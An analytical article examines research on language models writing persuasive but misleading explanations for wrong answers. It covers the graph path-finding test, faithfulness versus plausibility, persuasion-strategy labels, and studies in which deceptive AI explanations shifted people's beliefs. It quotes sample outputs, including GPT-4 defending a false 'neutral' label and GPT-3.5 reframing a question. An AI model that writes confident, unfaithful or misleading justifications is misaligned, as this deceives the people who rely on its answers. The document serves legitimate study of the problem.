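# Graph path-finding tests of language models and what they show about misleading explanations

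## Explanations, deduction and paths through a graph

In a graph path-finding test, a language model receives a set of points joined by links and has to return a route from one point to another. Researchers use these tests to measure multi-step deduction, which means reaching a conclusion through a chain of steps, each following from what came before. Language models can write convincing explanations for wrong answers. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) used path-finding to test whether that ability comes from deduction. The team had models look for a path to a different endpoint in a small graph. Many of the models failed as the graphs grew, and the team concluded that the misleading explanations rest on something besides logic.

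Judging that inference requires distinguishing whether a model can find a path, whether the explanation it writes is valid, and whether that explanation describes how the model reached its answer. A model can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

### What a model does when it explains an answer

A language model continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. When asked to explain an answer, the model does the same thing. The text now contains the question, the answer and the request, and the model continues it with the kind of sentences that tend to follow. It can draw on internal signals left over from its work on the answer, so the explanation may well be related to how the model reached the answer. But no step in this process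 looks up what happened and reports it.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, groups systems that write explanations according to whether they produce the answer or the explanation first. In the arrangement Sun calls "predict-then-explain", the model first draws an answer y from p(y | x), the probabilities of the various answers given the question x. It then draws an explanation z from p(z | x, y), so the answer is already fixed when the explanation begins.

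A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The steps, r, come from p(r | x), where x is the input, and the answer, y, comes from p(y | x, r), so the answer depends on the steps as well as the input. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, give a simple example: John has five apples and gives two to Jane, 5 − 2 = 3, so he has three left. According to Sun, researchers introduced the technique mainly to get better answers on arithmetic and other multi-step problems, and its use as an explanation was secondary.

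A chain of thought can be a mere justification even when it comes before the answer, because the model may lean so heavily towards one answer from the start that the steps make no difference.

Early chains of thought came from prompting alone, with an instruction or a few worked examples in the request. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

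The explanations in the 2024 study fit neither order exactly. Ajwani and colleagues gave a model a question and a wrong answer they had chosen, and told it to convince an audience that this answer was definitely correct. In the notation above, the model draws z from p(z | x, y*), where y* is the answer the researchers chose, and never draws y itself. They call this the "black-box" approach because the explainer has the input and the output but no information about the process that connected them. Students use chatbots in a similar way when they paste in an exercise with the answer from the back of the book and ask why the answer is right. If that answer is a misprint, the chatbot may still argue that it is correct.

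### Graphs, paths and breadth-first search

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called nodes, and links between some pairs of them, called edges. For example, a graph could have six nodes named S, P, Q, R, A and B, and five edges: S–P, P–A, S–Q, Q–R and R–B. Drawn with S at the left, this graph has two paths leaving S. The upper path goes through P and ends at A, and the lower path goes through Q and then R and ends at B.

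A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge joins each node to the next. For example, S, P, A is a path, but S, Q, A is not, because no edge joins Q to A.

This graph is also a tree, meaning that it is connected and contains no loop. In a tree, exactly one path joins any two nodes, provided that the path never doubles back. If we add a sixth edge between P and R, the graph is no longer a tree, because S, P, R and Q form a loop. B can then be reached from S by two paths, S, Q, R, B and S, P, R, B. The phrase "alternative path" can therefore mean two things. It can mean a path from the same start to a different endpoint, such as S, Q, R, B instead of S, P, A. It can also mean a second path from the same start to the same endpoint, such as S, P, R, B instead of S, Q, R, B, which is possible only with the extra edge. Ajwani and colleagues asked their models for a path to a different endpoint.

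Breadth-first search is the standard method for finding a path from S to B in the original tree from the list of edges alone. It works outwards from the start in rounds. The first round visits every neighbour of S, which gives P and Q. The second visits their neighbours, A and R. The third reaches B. If the searcher has recorded which node led to which, they can then trace the path back from B to R to Q to S and reverse it. The method finds a path whenever a finite graph contains one, and no other path has fewer edges.

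The first step is the difficult one. A searcher can't tell from the edges S–P and S–Q alone which one leads to B, because that depends on edges further along, and trying P first leads to a dead end at A. Path-finding therefore looks like a fair small-scale model of deduction, where the value of a first step often depends on the later steps it makes possible. Working backwards from B is easier in this tree, since at each node only one edge leads anywhere new.

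### An explanation as a path

Ajwani and colleagues treat explaining as path-finding. The question is the start node, each statement in the explanation is a node, each inference from one statement to the next is an edge, and the possible answers are the endpoints. An explanation is a path from the known to the unknown, and explaining a different answer means finding a path to a different endpoint.

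The six-node tree can represent an everyday case. Let S be "the kitchen lamp will not light". On one branch, let P be "its bulb stays dark in another lamp that works" and A be "the bulb has failed". On the other, let Q be "the house is old", R be "old wiring often fails", and B be "the wiring has failed". Someone who blames the bulb follows the path S, P, A, and someone who blames the wiring follows S, Q, R, B.

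The reasoning behind the test is that if a model argues for the wiring by deduction, moving from one statement to the next until it reaches the conclusion it needs, it should also be able to find a path through a graph whose nodes are meaningless letters and numbers. Ajwani and colleagues treat each node as one sentence, so their graphs are roughly the size of the explanations that the models wrote. Whether the two tasks are the same is open to dispute, because an explanation can include statements that don't follow from earlier ones. For example, "the house is old" does not follow from a dark lamp, but is something the speaker added.

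The comparison of texts with graphs is much older than language models. According to the RST site's *Introduction to RST*, one line of it began in about 1983 at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where a team was working on programs that could compose text. Bill Mann, Sandy Thompson and Christian Matthiessen noticed that no available theory of how the parts of a text fit together was detailed enough to guide the programming, so they developed Rhetorical Structure Theory. Mann and Thompson (1988), in *Rhetorical Structure Theory*, describe the structure of a text mainly through relations between its parts. One passage may state the cause of another, supply background to it, or elaborate on it. Typically one of the two carries the main point and the other supports it. These relations combine small units into larger ones until the whole text forms a tree.

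Ajwani and colleagues cite the theory as a seminal example of treating stretches of text as nodes and the relations between them as edges. In *eRST*, Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues (2024) extend the theory's trees to general graphs by allowing relations that break the tree shape and several relations at once. In both versions, an edge is not necessarily a step of deduction, because one passage can give background to another without either following from the other.

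The other precursor is the knowledge graph, a graph whose nodes stand for things or ideas and whose edges are labelled with the relation between them. In *ConceptNet 5.5*, Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) present one that connects ordinary words and phrases. They collected its contents from expert-made resources, crowds of volunteers and games designed to gather knowledge. An edge might record that a gambler is capable of losing money.

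The commonsense questions in the 2024 study also come from ConceptNet. The study took them from ECQA, which adds explanations to the multiple-choice questions in *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018). *CommonsenseQA* built its questions from ConceptNet edges. Paid workers saw one concept, such as "river", and three others that ConceptNet links to it by the same relation, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", which can all be found at a river. For each of the three, the workers wrote a question that the other two would not answer. For example, "bridge" is the answer to a question about where on a river a person can stand to see water falling without getting wet. The workers then added two wrong answers to each question, one that had the same ConceptNet relation and one they made up. Wrong answers chosen at random would have been too easy to rule out from surface clues.

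As a result, three of the four wrong answers to a typical question have the same kind of edge to the question's main concept as the right answer. An argument for "waterfall" can therefore start from a genuine link. The detail about staying dry rules the waterfall out, and that detail is in the question but not in the graph. Talmor and colleagues also didn't tell the workers the name of the relation, and the workers often wrote questions about some other connection. Choosing the right answer therefore takes more than following edges, even though the questions were built from a real graph.

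### Valid, plausible, faithful and adversarially helpful explanations

Suppose the bulb in the dark lamp really has failed, and an electrician explains the problem to the homeowner.

An explanation is valid if its statements are true and each step follows from what came before. For example, "The bulb stays dark in another lamp that works, so the bulb has failed" is valid regardless of who says it or why. In a graph, a path is valid if it uses only nodes and edges that the graph contains. Logicians use the word more loosely, and count an argument with false premises as valid if the conclusion follows from them.

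Agarwal and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding, whether or not it is true. Suppose an electrician tells the owner of a house with sound wiring, "The house is old, old wiring often fails, so the wiring has failed." Most owners of old houses will find this reasonable, although the last step does not follow. Ajwani and colleagues would also call the explanation adversarially helpful, because it makes a wrong answer look correct. The term applies whether the electrician is mistaken or wants to sell a rewiring. Ajwani and colleagues grant that their notion overlaps with plausibility, but they distinguish the two by their value: "Plausibility is a feature, but adversarial helpfulness is a bug."

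A faithful explanation describes how the explainer actually reached the answer. Suppose the electrician said "the bulb" only because his last four calls had all turned out to be bulbs. He had also tried the bulb in another lamp, but that test played no part in his verdict. If he tells the owner about the test, his explanation is valid and plausible but unfaithful. The faithful explanation would be "it usually is the bulb", which proves very little. If he had blamed the wiring because he had spent the week repairing wiring, and said so, his explanation would have been faithful even though his answer was wrong.

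A language model's real grounds, like the electrician's, are whatever produced the answer. For the model that is a computation, which nobody can read directly. *Walk the Talk* (Matton, 2025) defines faithfulness in a way researchers can measure, by comparing the concepts in a question that the explanation implies were influential with those that actually influenced the answer. On a task about social bias, it reports explanations that hid the influence of bias on the answer. The difference between the implied and actual influences can be large or small. This fits an earlier proposal, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), to judge faithfulness by degree because a yes-or-no standard may be one that no explanation can realistically meet.

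In the first version of the 2024 paper, Ajwani and colleagues use the graph to draw the distinction differently. They compare an adversarially helpful explanation to a path that leads to the wrong endpoint, whether or not any node along the way is also wrong. They compare an unfaithful explanation to a path that goes through wrong nodes or edges but still reaches the right endpoint. In the lamp tree, if A is the right answer, the path S, Q, R, B would be adversarially helpful, and the path S, Q, A (the house is old, therefore the bulb has failed) would be unfaithful.

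The second half of the picture describes invalid explanations rather than unfaithful ones in the usual sense. "The house is old, therefore the bulb has failed" is an invalid argument for a true conclusion, but it would be a faithful explanation if the electrician had really reasoned that way. If he instead cites a test that played no part in his verdict, his explanation is unfaithful, yet it follows S, P, A without a wrong node, so the picture can't show what is wrong with it. The picture also ties unfaithfulness to right answers, so an explanation of a wrong answer could never count as unfaithful.

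In the second version of their paper, Ajwani and colleagues define faithfulness without reference to correctness, as Agarwal and colleagues do. An explanation of a wrong answer can then be faithful or unfaithful, as long as the model arrived at the answer itself. When the experimenters supply the answer, as they did in 2024, the model did not reach it through any process that its explanation could describe.

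## From a failed path to a claim about explanations

Ajwani and colleagues draw a conclusion about written explanations from a result about graphs. They don't lay the argument out step by step, but it comes to something like this:

1. To explain another answer by deduction, a model has to find a path from what the question states to that answer.
2. A model that can find such a path through meaningful sentences can also find one through bare symbols.
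3. The models fail to find paths through bare symbols, in graphs about the size of their explanations.
4. The same models write convincing explanations of wrong answers.
5. Therefore something besides deduction produces those explanations.

Anyone who accepts the four premises has to accept the conclusion. All four are open to objection, though.

### No valid path leads to a false answer

Each graph in the 2024 test has several branches of equal length that leave one root node. Every branch ends in a lettered answer, so every answer has a valid path. By contrast, a valid deduction from true statements can't reach a false answer. Anyone arguing for a false answer has to use a false statement or a step that doesn't follow.

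For example, the 2024 study used commonsense questions and SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task in SNLI is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first ("entailment"), conflicts with it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). In one pair, the first sentence describes two young boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water. The second sentence, which describes two boys throwing pebbles into a body of water, plainly follows. The team told OpenAI's GPT-4 to defend "neutral", and it argued that the second sentence was accurate but not comprehensive because it left out the clothes and the dirt path.

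GPT-4 reached the wrong answer by reasoning correctly from a false definition, that "neutral" means "accurate but incomplete". In graph terms, it added an edge the problem did not contain. The path-finding test gives no credit for this, because a model's answer has to match a path in the graph. But the explaining task can require a model to add an edge.

The graph is a better model of an answer that is only second-best. For each commonsense question, the team hand-picked a wrong answer that they considered only slightly worse than the official one. One question was what the government sometimes has too much of, and the options included "control" and "trouble". ChatGPT had to argue for "trouble", which many people would accept without an argument. Before seeing an explanation, the study's readers rated such answers, on average, near or above the midpoint of the scale. The midpoint meant that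 another answer was comparable and both were acceptable.

The team also left out the cases where they could see no path. They found it almost impossible for people or models to argue logically that an entailed sentence contradicts the first one, or the reverse, so they asked only for arguments that a pair was neutral. They also skipped some very concrete commonsense questions because more abstract ones seemed to give a stronger effect.

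These choices bring the material closer to the graph, but they also make the wrong answers easier to defend, so the explanations for them are less misleading. An honest person could argue for "trouble". The argument for "neutral" is a much clearer case of a misleading explanation, but the graph no longer represents that task.

### Letters, numbers and train journeys

People often fail with symbols at a problem they can solve in familiar terms, even though the validity of a deduction doesn't depend on its subject. So a model that can reason with sentences might not be able to reason with symbols. The best-known evidence about people comes from the selection task, a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason.

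Four cards show D, K, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and the question is which cards you need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The answer is D and 7, because the D might not have a 3 on its back and the 7 might have a D. You don't need to turn over the 3, because no letter on its back could break the rule. According to *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the first 128 students Wason tested got it right.

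Wason and Shapiro (1971), in *Natural and contrived experience in a reasoning problem*, compared this version with a familiar one. They gave the letters and numbers to half of their 32 subjects, who were first-year psychology students at University College London. For the other half, each card stood for a journey the experimenter had made, with the destination on one side and the transport on the other. The cards showed Manchester, Leeds, Car and Train, and in one variant the experimenter's claim was "Every time I go to Manchester I travel by car". The right cards are Manchester and Train, for the same reason as before. Ten of the 16 students given the journey version solved it, compared with two of the 16 given letters and numbers.

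Wason and Shapiro assigned students to the two groups alternately, so the letters group would presumably have done about as well with the journeys. Fourteen students in that group failed with the letters. By the 2024 argument, any of them who could solve the journey version must do it by something besides deduction. That may be true, but their failure with the letters doesn't establish it. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, cite earlier work in which even mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians scored below 50% on the arbitrary version, and it would be a mistake to conclude from those scores that mathematicians can't deduce.

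Another experiment in the 1971 paper suggests that people can have the relevant knowledge and still fail to apply it. Wason and Shapiro had 24 students practise on 24 cards, one at a time. Half of the students turned each card over and judged whether it made the rule true or false, or was irrelevant. They almost never misjudged a card, but when they then had to choose which of four cards to turn, only two of the twelve chose correctly. The other half had to think up values that would make the rule true or false, and five of those twelve succeeded. Wason and Shapiro suspected that abstract material interferes more with generating the alternatives people need to consider than with recognising the right solution. The 2024 test also requires an alternative and uses letters and numbers.

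One reply in favour of Ajwani and colleagues is that familiar content may help because it makes deduction unnecessary. Wason and Shapiro offered three hypotheses about why the journeys were easier: the terms are concrete, the relation between them (travelling) is concrete, or the four journeys form a coherent whole, so that people attend to every card. In discussing the third, they added that people might "read off" the solution from stored knowledge. If so, the students who solved the journey version weren't deducing either, and the abstract version is the better test of deduction.

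The later evidence is mixed. The psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox reported in 1982 that they could not reproduce the travel result with American subjects, according to *Psychology Classics*, a blog post from Psychology in Action. That would make sense if the help came from particular memories rather than from concreteness itself. But Griggs and Cox also asked people to imagine being police officers in a bar, checking that anyone drinking beer was over 21, and 75% solved that version, according to the science magazine Nautilus. The task is slightly different, because a police officer takes the rule for granted and looks for people who break it, while Wason's subjects had to find out whether the rule was true.

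Lampinen and colleagues collected new human data, and their participants did not do significantly better than chance overall. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, did beat chance with realistic rules, but not with arbitrary ones. Simple recall should be quick, so their success looks more like reasoning that needs familiar content, although people who take their time may also differ from the rest in other ways. Psychologists have not settled why people choose the cards they do. *The Wason Selection Task*, a meta-analysis of hundreds of experiments, lists 15 theories.

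Language models may not resemble people, though Lampinen and colleagues found that models also tend to do better when the content is realistic. Still, these findings mean that treating sentences as interchangeable with symbols needs evidence. The 2024 study has none, because the team never tested a graph with meaningful node names. They compared names that follow a pattern, such as "2_1" and "2_2", with random characters, and neither kind means anything. A direct test would give the same model a tree like the one about the kitchen lamp, once in full sentences and once in random characters, and compare the results.

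### An ability that may go unused

If both the comparison with paths and the step to symbols hold, a model must be able to find paths through symbols to explain an answer by deduction. Failure would then be evidence that the model cannot explain its answers this way, but success would not show that it does. An electrician who blames the bulb out of habit may know how to test it, and a model that finds every path in a graph may still write its explanations by putting together sentences that sound right.

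The test can therefore provide evidence against deduction but never for it. This limits what it can show about GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, the only models in the study whose scores did not fall to zero when random characters replaced the patterned names. The argument assumes that a model simply fails the task, which is not true of these two. Their explanations may rest on deduction or on something else, and the test can't show which. The same applies to any later model that can find the paths.

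Ajwani and colleagues looked for deduction more directly by having GPT-4 Turbo label the persuasion strategies in each explanation. One label, "complex inference", meant a chain of sound deductions leading to the alternative answer. GPT-4 Turbo applied it to between 1% and 9% of explanations, depending on the explaining model and the type of problem, which supports the conclusion without any graph. But when the team used a different list of strategies, GPT-4 Turbo found "logical appeal" in 58% to 78% of explanations of commonsense answers. An appeal to logic need not be sound, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show how much an estimate of the role of logic depends on the definition.

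### Which models fail and which convince

The argument also depends on there being models that fail at the graphs but still convince people, and the evidence for such models is thin. Readers rated explanations from GPT-4, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. GPT-4's explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers most, by 0.57 points on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.10 for ChatGPT and 0.06 for Claude. But GPT-4, the clearest case of a convincing explainer, was also the best at the graphs and could find some of the paths.

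One weakness of this comparison is that the answers GPT-4 defended started with the lowest average rating, which gave them more room to rise, though they still ended with the lowest. The average ratings before readers saw any explanation differed between models by more than the explanations changed any of them. Three models are also too few to support a firm ranking by persuasiveness.

The human ratings also cover only the commonsense questions, where the wrong answers were defensible. Only other language models judged the explanations for the sentence pairs, where "neutral" is often plainly false. Ajwani and colleagues advise caution with these models' scores, which did not correlate significantly with the human ratings on the commonsense questions. The study therefore gives little evidence that people find the explanations convincing when no valid path exists.

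### How the conclusion changed between versions

How much these objections matter depends on which conclusion one draws from the study. The modest conclusion is that deduction alone does not account for the misleading explanations. In the abstract of the first version, Ajwani and colleagues wrote that "some" models cannot find alternative paths, and that this indicates their misleading explanations "aren't produced by only logical deductions". In the introduction they wrote, even more cautiously, that producing such explanations "may involve more than" deductive reasoning and logical inference.

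This conclusion is true for answers that are really false, and no experiment is needed to show it. Anyone who explains a false answer must add something, as GPT-4 did with its definition of "neutral". The conclusion is in doubt only for the second-best answers, which a careful person might support with a fair argument. For those, the labels on the explanations are more relevant evidence than the graphs.

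The wording is stronger in the second version of the paper. "Some LLMs" became "Most LLMs", and the abstract now says "rather than logical deductions" where it had said "only". The new wording appears to rule out any role for deduction, which the first version allowed. Elsewhere in the second version, Ajwani and colleagues describe reliance on naming patterns as "leading to misleading explanations", and their conclusion points to "lexical cues", meaning hints in a problem's words or names as opposed to its structure.

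That is a causal claim, and the graph experiment can't support it. In the graphs with patterned names, every node on a branch shared a number, as "2_1" and "2_2" do, so a model could write out the branch by continuing the pattern, without consulting the edges. Scores dropped after the team removed the pattern, which is good evidence that models had relied on it in the graphs. But the sentences of an explanation have no numbers to show which comes next. Applying the finding to explanations requires counting both the "2" in "2_1" and the meaning of a word like "trouble" as lexical. A numbering pattern lets a model skip the reasoning, whereas the meaning of a word is often part of what makes a deduction valid. For example, "two young boys" implies "two boys" because of what the words mean, so a model that relies on the words may still be deducing.

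The comparison between models doesn't support the causal claim either. If trouble with structure led to misleading explanations, the models that were worst at the graphs should have misled readers most, and GPT-4 should have been among the least persuasive. The ratings may not be reliable, but they suggest the opposite. Skill with structure may help a model to mislead. To defend "neutral", GPT-4 needed a definition that would make the answer right and then details of the scene that fitted the definition, which takes some ability to work backwards from a conclusion. On this account, the fault is in the model's choice of starting point, and the steps from there can be quite good.

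Ajwani and colleagues can partly reply that they never blamed wording alone. In the first version, they wrote that the structure and the lexical contents "jointly contribute", and that a model unable to handle the structure can still use the lexical contents to produce a misleading explanation. In the second version, they again wrote that "multiple factors jointly contribute". This account fits the results better than the causal claim does, because it allows a model like GPT-4 to draw on both structure and lexical contents. But it fits poorly with the phrase "rather than logical deductions" in the second version's abstract.

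Almost any result would fit the joint account. If a model fails at the graphs but still persuades readers, the wording must be persuading them, and if it succeeds at the graphs, the wording and the steps may both contribute. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to change an explanation's wording and keep its steps, or break one step and keep most of the wording, and then ask readers how convinced they are. Ajwani and colleagues changed the names in the graphs but did not make a matching change in the explanations.

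## What misleading explanations contain and how readers respond

Ajwani and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo label the persuasive devices in each explanation, and they paid people to rate the wrong answers before and after reading an explanation. Both parts of the study lack a comparison they need, though later experiments with readers partly supply what is missing.

### What the prompts asked for

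For each of 500 commonsense questions, the team gave the explaining model the question, its five options and the wrong answer they had picked. They told the model to convince the audience that this answer was "definitely correct", using at most three sentences to support it, one sentence against each of the other options, and a short conclusion. The prompt ended with a request for a strong argument and the instruction "do not acknowledge that the other options are possible". For SNLI, the team used 300 pairs whose correct label was "entailment" and 300 whose correct label was "contradiction", and asked for three or four lines arguing that the pair was neutral.

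These instructions account for part of what the explanations contain. GPT-4 Turbo detected "confidence manipulation", which includes assertive language, in 38% to 65% of commonsense explanations and 62% to 78% of SNLI explanations, depending on the explaining model. But a model told to argue that an answer is definitely correct would almost inevitably sound confident, and Ajwani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the tone may come from their prompts. Similarly, 79% to 90% of commonsense explanations played up the chosen answer's advantages over the others, but the prompt required a sentence against every other option.

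The team tried other prompts and got similar explanations, as long as they told the model to convince the audience. They don't report what happens without that instruction. For example, a student might paste in a misprinted answer and ask why it is right, without asking the model to persuade anyone. The model might still argue for the misprint, or it might point out the mistake, but the 2024 results don't show how often each would happen.

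### One explanation, sentence by sentence

Ajwani and colleagues print excerpts from two explanations. One is from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ChatGPT model in the study, which had to argue that the government sometimes has too much "trouble" rather than too much "control". The team cut the passages without persuasive devices, leaving three sentences.

According to the first explanation, the government sometimes has "too much trouble in dealing with various issues, conflicts, and challenges". This repeats the question with the answer filled in and adds a phrase that changes its meaning. The question is about something the government has too much of, but "trouble in dealing with" issues means difficulty with a task. Hardly anyone would deny that governments have difficulties, so the reader agrees, but to a slightly different claim from the one in the question. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the quoted sentence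 as selective use of evidence and facts.

The second sentence, "This can impede progress and hinder effective decision-making," is true, but it describes a consequence of trouble. It gives no reason to think "trouble" is the right answer, because too much control can also hinder decisions. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the second sentence "reframing the question", although the meaning changed one sentence earlier.

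The third sentence concludes that the option is "definitely" correct, using the prompt's own word. Neither of the earlier sentences compares trouble with control.

This explanation starts at the answer and stays there, so in graph terms it has no path. It supports Ajwani and colleagues' argument more directly than their graphs do, because it could persuade someone without any chain of deductions. But it is only one example, and they chose it.

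GPT-4's defence of "neutral" for the boys throwing pebbles does have steps, which follow from its false definition of the word. But it also includes the statement that the missing details "don't change the essential truth being conveyed", which it identifies as the boys' throwing of the pebbles. The second sentence of the pair states that same truth, so the explanation implies that the first sentence establishes the second, which is the definition of "entailment". A reader who knew that definition could refute the explanation from its own text.

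### What the labels count

Ajwani and colleagues listed ten strategies and gave GPT-4 Turbo a short definition of each. "Reframing the question" means subtly reinterpreting the question to fit the answer. "Selective evidence" means using only the evidence for an answer. The team then repeated this with 40 strategies that Zeng and colleagues had compiled for research on persuading models to break their rules. The ranges below cover GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5.

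| Label | List | Commonsense, per 100 | SNLI, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reframing the question | Ten strategies | 48–57 | 92–95 |
| Selective evidence | Ten strategies | 67–79 | 43–67 |
| Selective fact presentation | Ten strategies | 67–72 | 37–56 |
| Complex inference | Ten strategies | 1–4 | 3–9 |
| Logical appeal | Forty strategies | 58–78 | 4–22 |
| Framing | Forty strategies | 33–61 | 0–9 |
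| Encouragement | Forty strategies | 17–32 | 40–72 |
| False information | Forty strategies | 0–4 | 0 |

The low counts for complex inference seem to be good evidence that the explanations seldom rest on deduction, even though GPT-4 Turbo applied this label too often. It was supposed to use the label only for sound deductions, which can't lead to a false answer. "Neutral" is false for nearly every SNLI pair in the study, apart from any that the dataset itself mislabels, so the right count for those pairs is close to zero. Yet GPT-4 Turbo applied the label more often there than to the commonsense answers, some of which a person could defend soundly. Its highest count, 9 in 100, was for GPT-4's arguments that entailed pairs were neutral. It must have accepted some bad arguments as sound or applied the definition loosely. This error inflates the count, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion that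 deduction is rare, but it makes the labels hard to trust in general.

The two lists are also inconsistent. Different definitions may explain the gap between "complex inference" and "logical appeal", but they less easily explain why GPT-4 Turbo found reframing in over 90% of SNLI explanations and framing in under 10%, since the two terms are similar in meaning. "Encouragement" is also a strange label for an argument about whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4 Turbo was given a list and told to identify the persuasion strategies in a text, so it may have picked whichever labels fitted least badly. Ajwani and colleagues report no check of its choices against human judgement.

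A larger gap is that the team never labelled explanations of right answers. They expect models to use the same strategies there, and they note that selectivity is desirable in human explanations. For example, an electrician who correctly blames the bulb will mention the test with the other lamp and leave out the age of the house. If the strategies are equally common in explanations of right and wrong answers, the counts show only how these models argue, not what makes an argument misleading. Ajwani and colleagues suggest that guarding against a small set of strategies could largely prevent the problem, but without this comparison nobody can tell whether such a guard would block more bad explanations than good ones.

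### How readers rated the answers

To measure the effect on people, the team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a commonsense question with the wrong answer marked as "tentative" and rated how convincing that answer was by choosing 1, 3 or 5. The worker then saw the explanation, rated the answer again, and rated the explanation's fluency and factual correctness. Three workers rated each explanation.

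| Explaining model | Answer before | Answer after | Change | Factual correctness of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 | +0.57 | 4.68 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 | +0.06 | 3.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.74 | 3.84 | +0.10 | 4.04 |

All three changes are statistically significant, but they differ greatly in size. Workers could only change a rating in steps of two points, so a rise of 0.57 is equivalent to about 28 of every 100 ratings moving up one step. The equivalent is 5 in 100 for GPT-3.5 and 3 in 100 for Claude.

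The workers' ratings from before they read the explanations are puzzling, because they can't depend on which model wrote the explanation. If all three models defended the same 500 answers, the three averages should be almost equal, but the highest exceeds the lowest by 0.78. The team also had three other language models rate the answers, and those models gave identical "before" scores in all three cases, which suggests that the questions and answers were the same. If so, the difference came from the workers. Those who rated GPT-4's explanations may have been harsher at first, which left more room to persuade them, and GPT-4's lead may partly reflect who did the rating. Ajwani and colleagues also report poor agreement between raters, which they attribute to the website spreading the tasks over more than three people.

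The experiment had no control group either. Every worker answered the same question twice, and in between read a text that the page presented as an explanation for the answer. Some may have raised their rating because the set-up seemed to call for it, or because they found any explanation more convincing than none. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1978 experiment in which people were more likely to grant a request that came with a reason, even a trivial or nonsensical one. To rule out these possibilities, a second group would have to read an explanation with no content, such as "This is the right answer because it is the best option." Ajwani and colleagues mention testing uninformative explanations as further work.

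The scores from the three evaluating models provide little evidence that the explanations also mislead language models. Each evaluator was given the same texts as the workers, and the team recorded whether it gave "1", "3" or "5" the highest probability. GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 wrote different explanations, so their average scores for convincingness after the explanation, fluency and correctness should differ. But in 26 of 27 comparisons, the averages for all three are identical to two decimal places. In the other, Claude scored 2.95 for correctness and the other two scored 2.98. Some evaluators answered "3" almost every time, which would produce identical averages whatever the text. That can't explain the results from the evaluator WizardLM, whose averages range from 3.08 to 4.95 across tasks and scores but never differ between explaining models. Either the evaluators' answers barely depended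 on the text or there is a mistake in the published table.

### A verdict with and without reasons

Danry and colleagues included a version of the missing control. They had 589 people in the United States rate 20 news headlines each on a sliding scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, an AI system gave its verdict and people could revise theirs. The system told 289 of them only "This is true" or "This is false", and gave the other 300 a reason as well. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

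GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, wrote the explanations by completing "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because..." for each headline. The team ranked the results automatically, checked them, and kept one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines, so people saw selected explanations rather than the model's typical output.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. So explanations do mislead people more than a wrong answer alone, and this is the best evidence for that claim among the experiments here. But the verdict alone accounts for about 70% of the combined effect in both cases, so much of an explanation's apparent effect may come from telling people the answer.

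The paper's title makes a different claim, that deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones. On average, deceptive explanations moved ratings 0.40 points further than honest ones for true headlines and 0.29 points further for false ones. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and they measured the size of the change in either direction, which favours deception. If people start out mostly right, deceptive explanations have more room to move their ratings, even if they are no more convincing. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one.

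The study's result on logic matters more for the question of deduction. It counted an explanation as valid if the conclusion followed from the premises, even if the premises were false. When a deceptive explanation defended a false headline, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid. Readers therefore seem to give some weight to whether the conclusion follows, which counts against the idea that misleading explanations work by something other than logic.

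The evidence for this is fairly weak, though. With 28 headlines, each comparison depends on a handful of texts. The analysis also treats ratings as independent, although each person gave 20 of them, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. When the explanation attacked a true headline, invalid explanations lowered belief as much as valid ones, and if anything a little more. Readers may also have noticed that the invalid explanations were irrelevant, rather than that their logic was bad. MIT Media Lab's web summary of the project, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), describes these explanations as ones that "were unrelated to the news title", and spotting an irrelevant reason takes less skill than spotting a gap in an argument.

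People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were no less affected by deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, covers 1,192 people, about half of whom judged trivia instead of news. One of its examples shows how hard it is to prepare such material. The team lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and marks as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are orange, so the explanation marked as deceptive is correct. The results for headlines don't depend on this example.

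### Longer explanations and more confidence

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the wrong answers and had a model defend them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) instead let models choose their own answers and explain them. The 301 participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Most of the questions came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test covering subjects from high-school to professional level, and the rest were trivia. The team picked questions on which the models varied in confidence, and the models got between half and two-thirds of them right.

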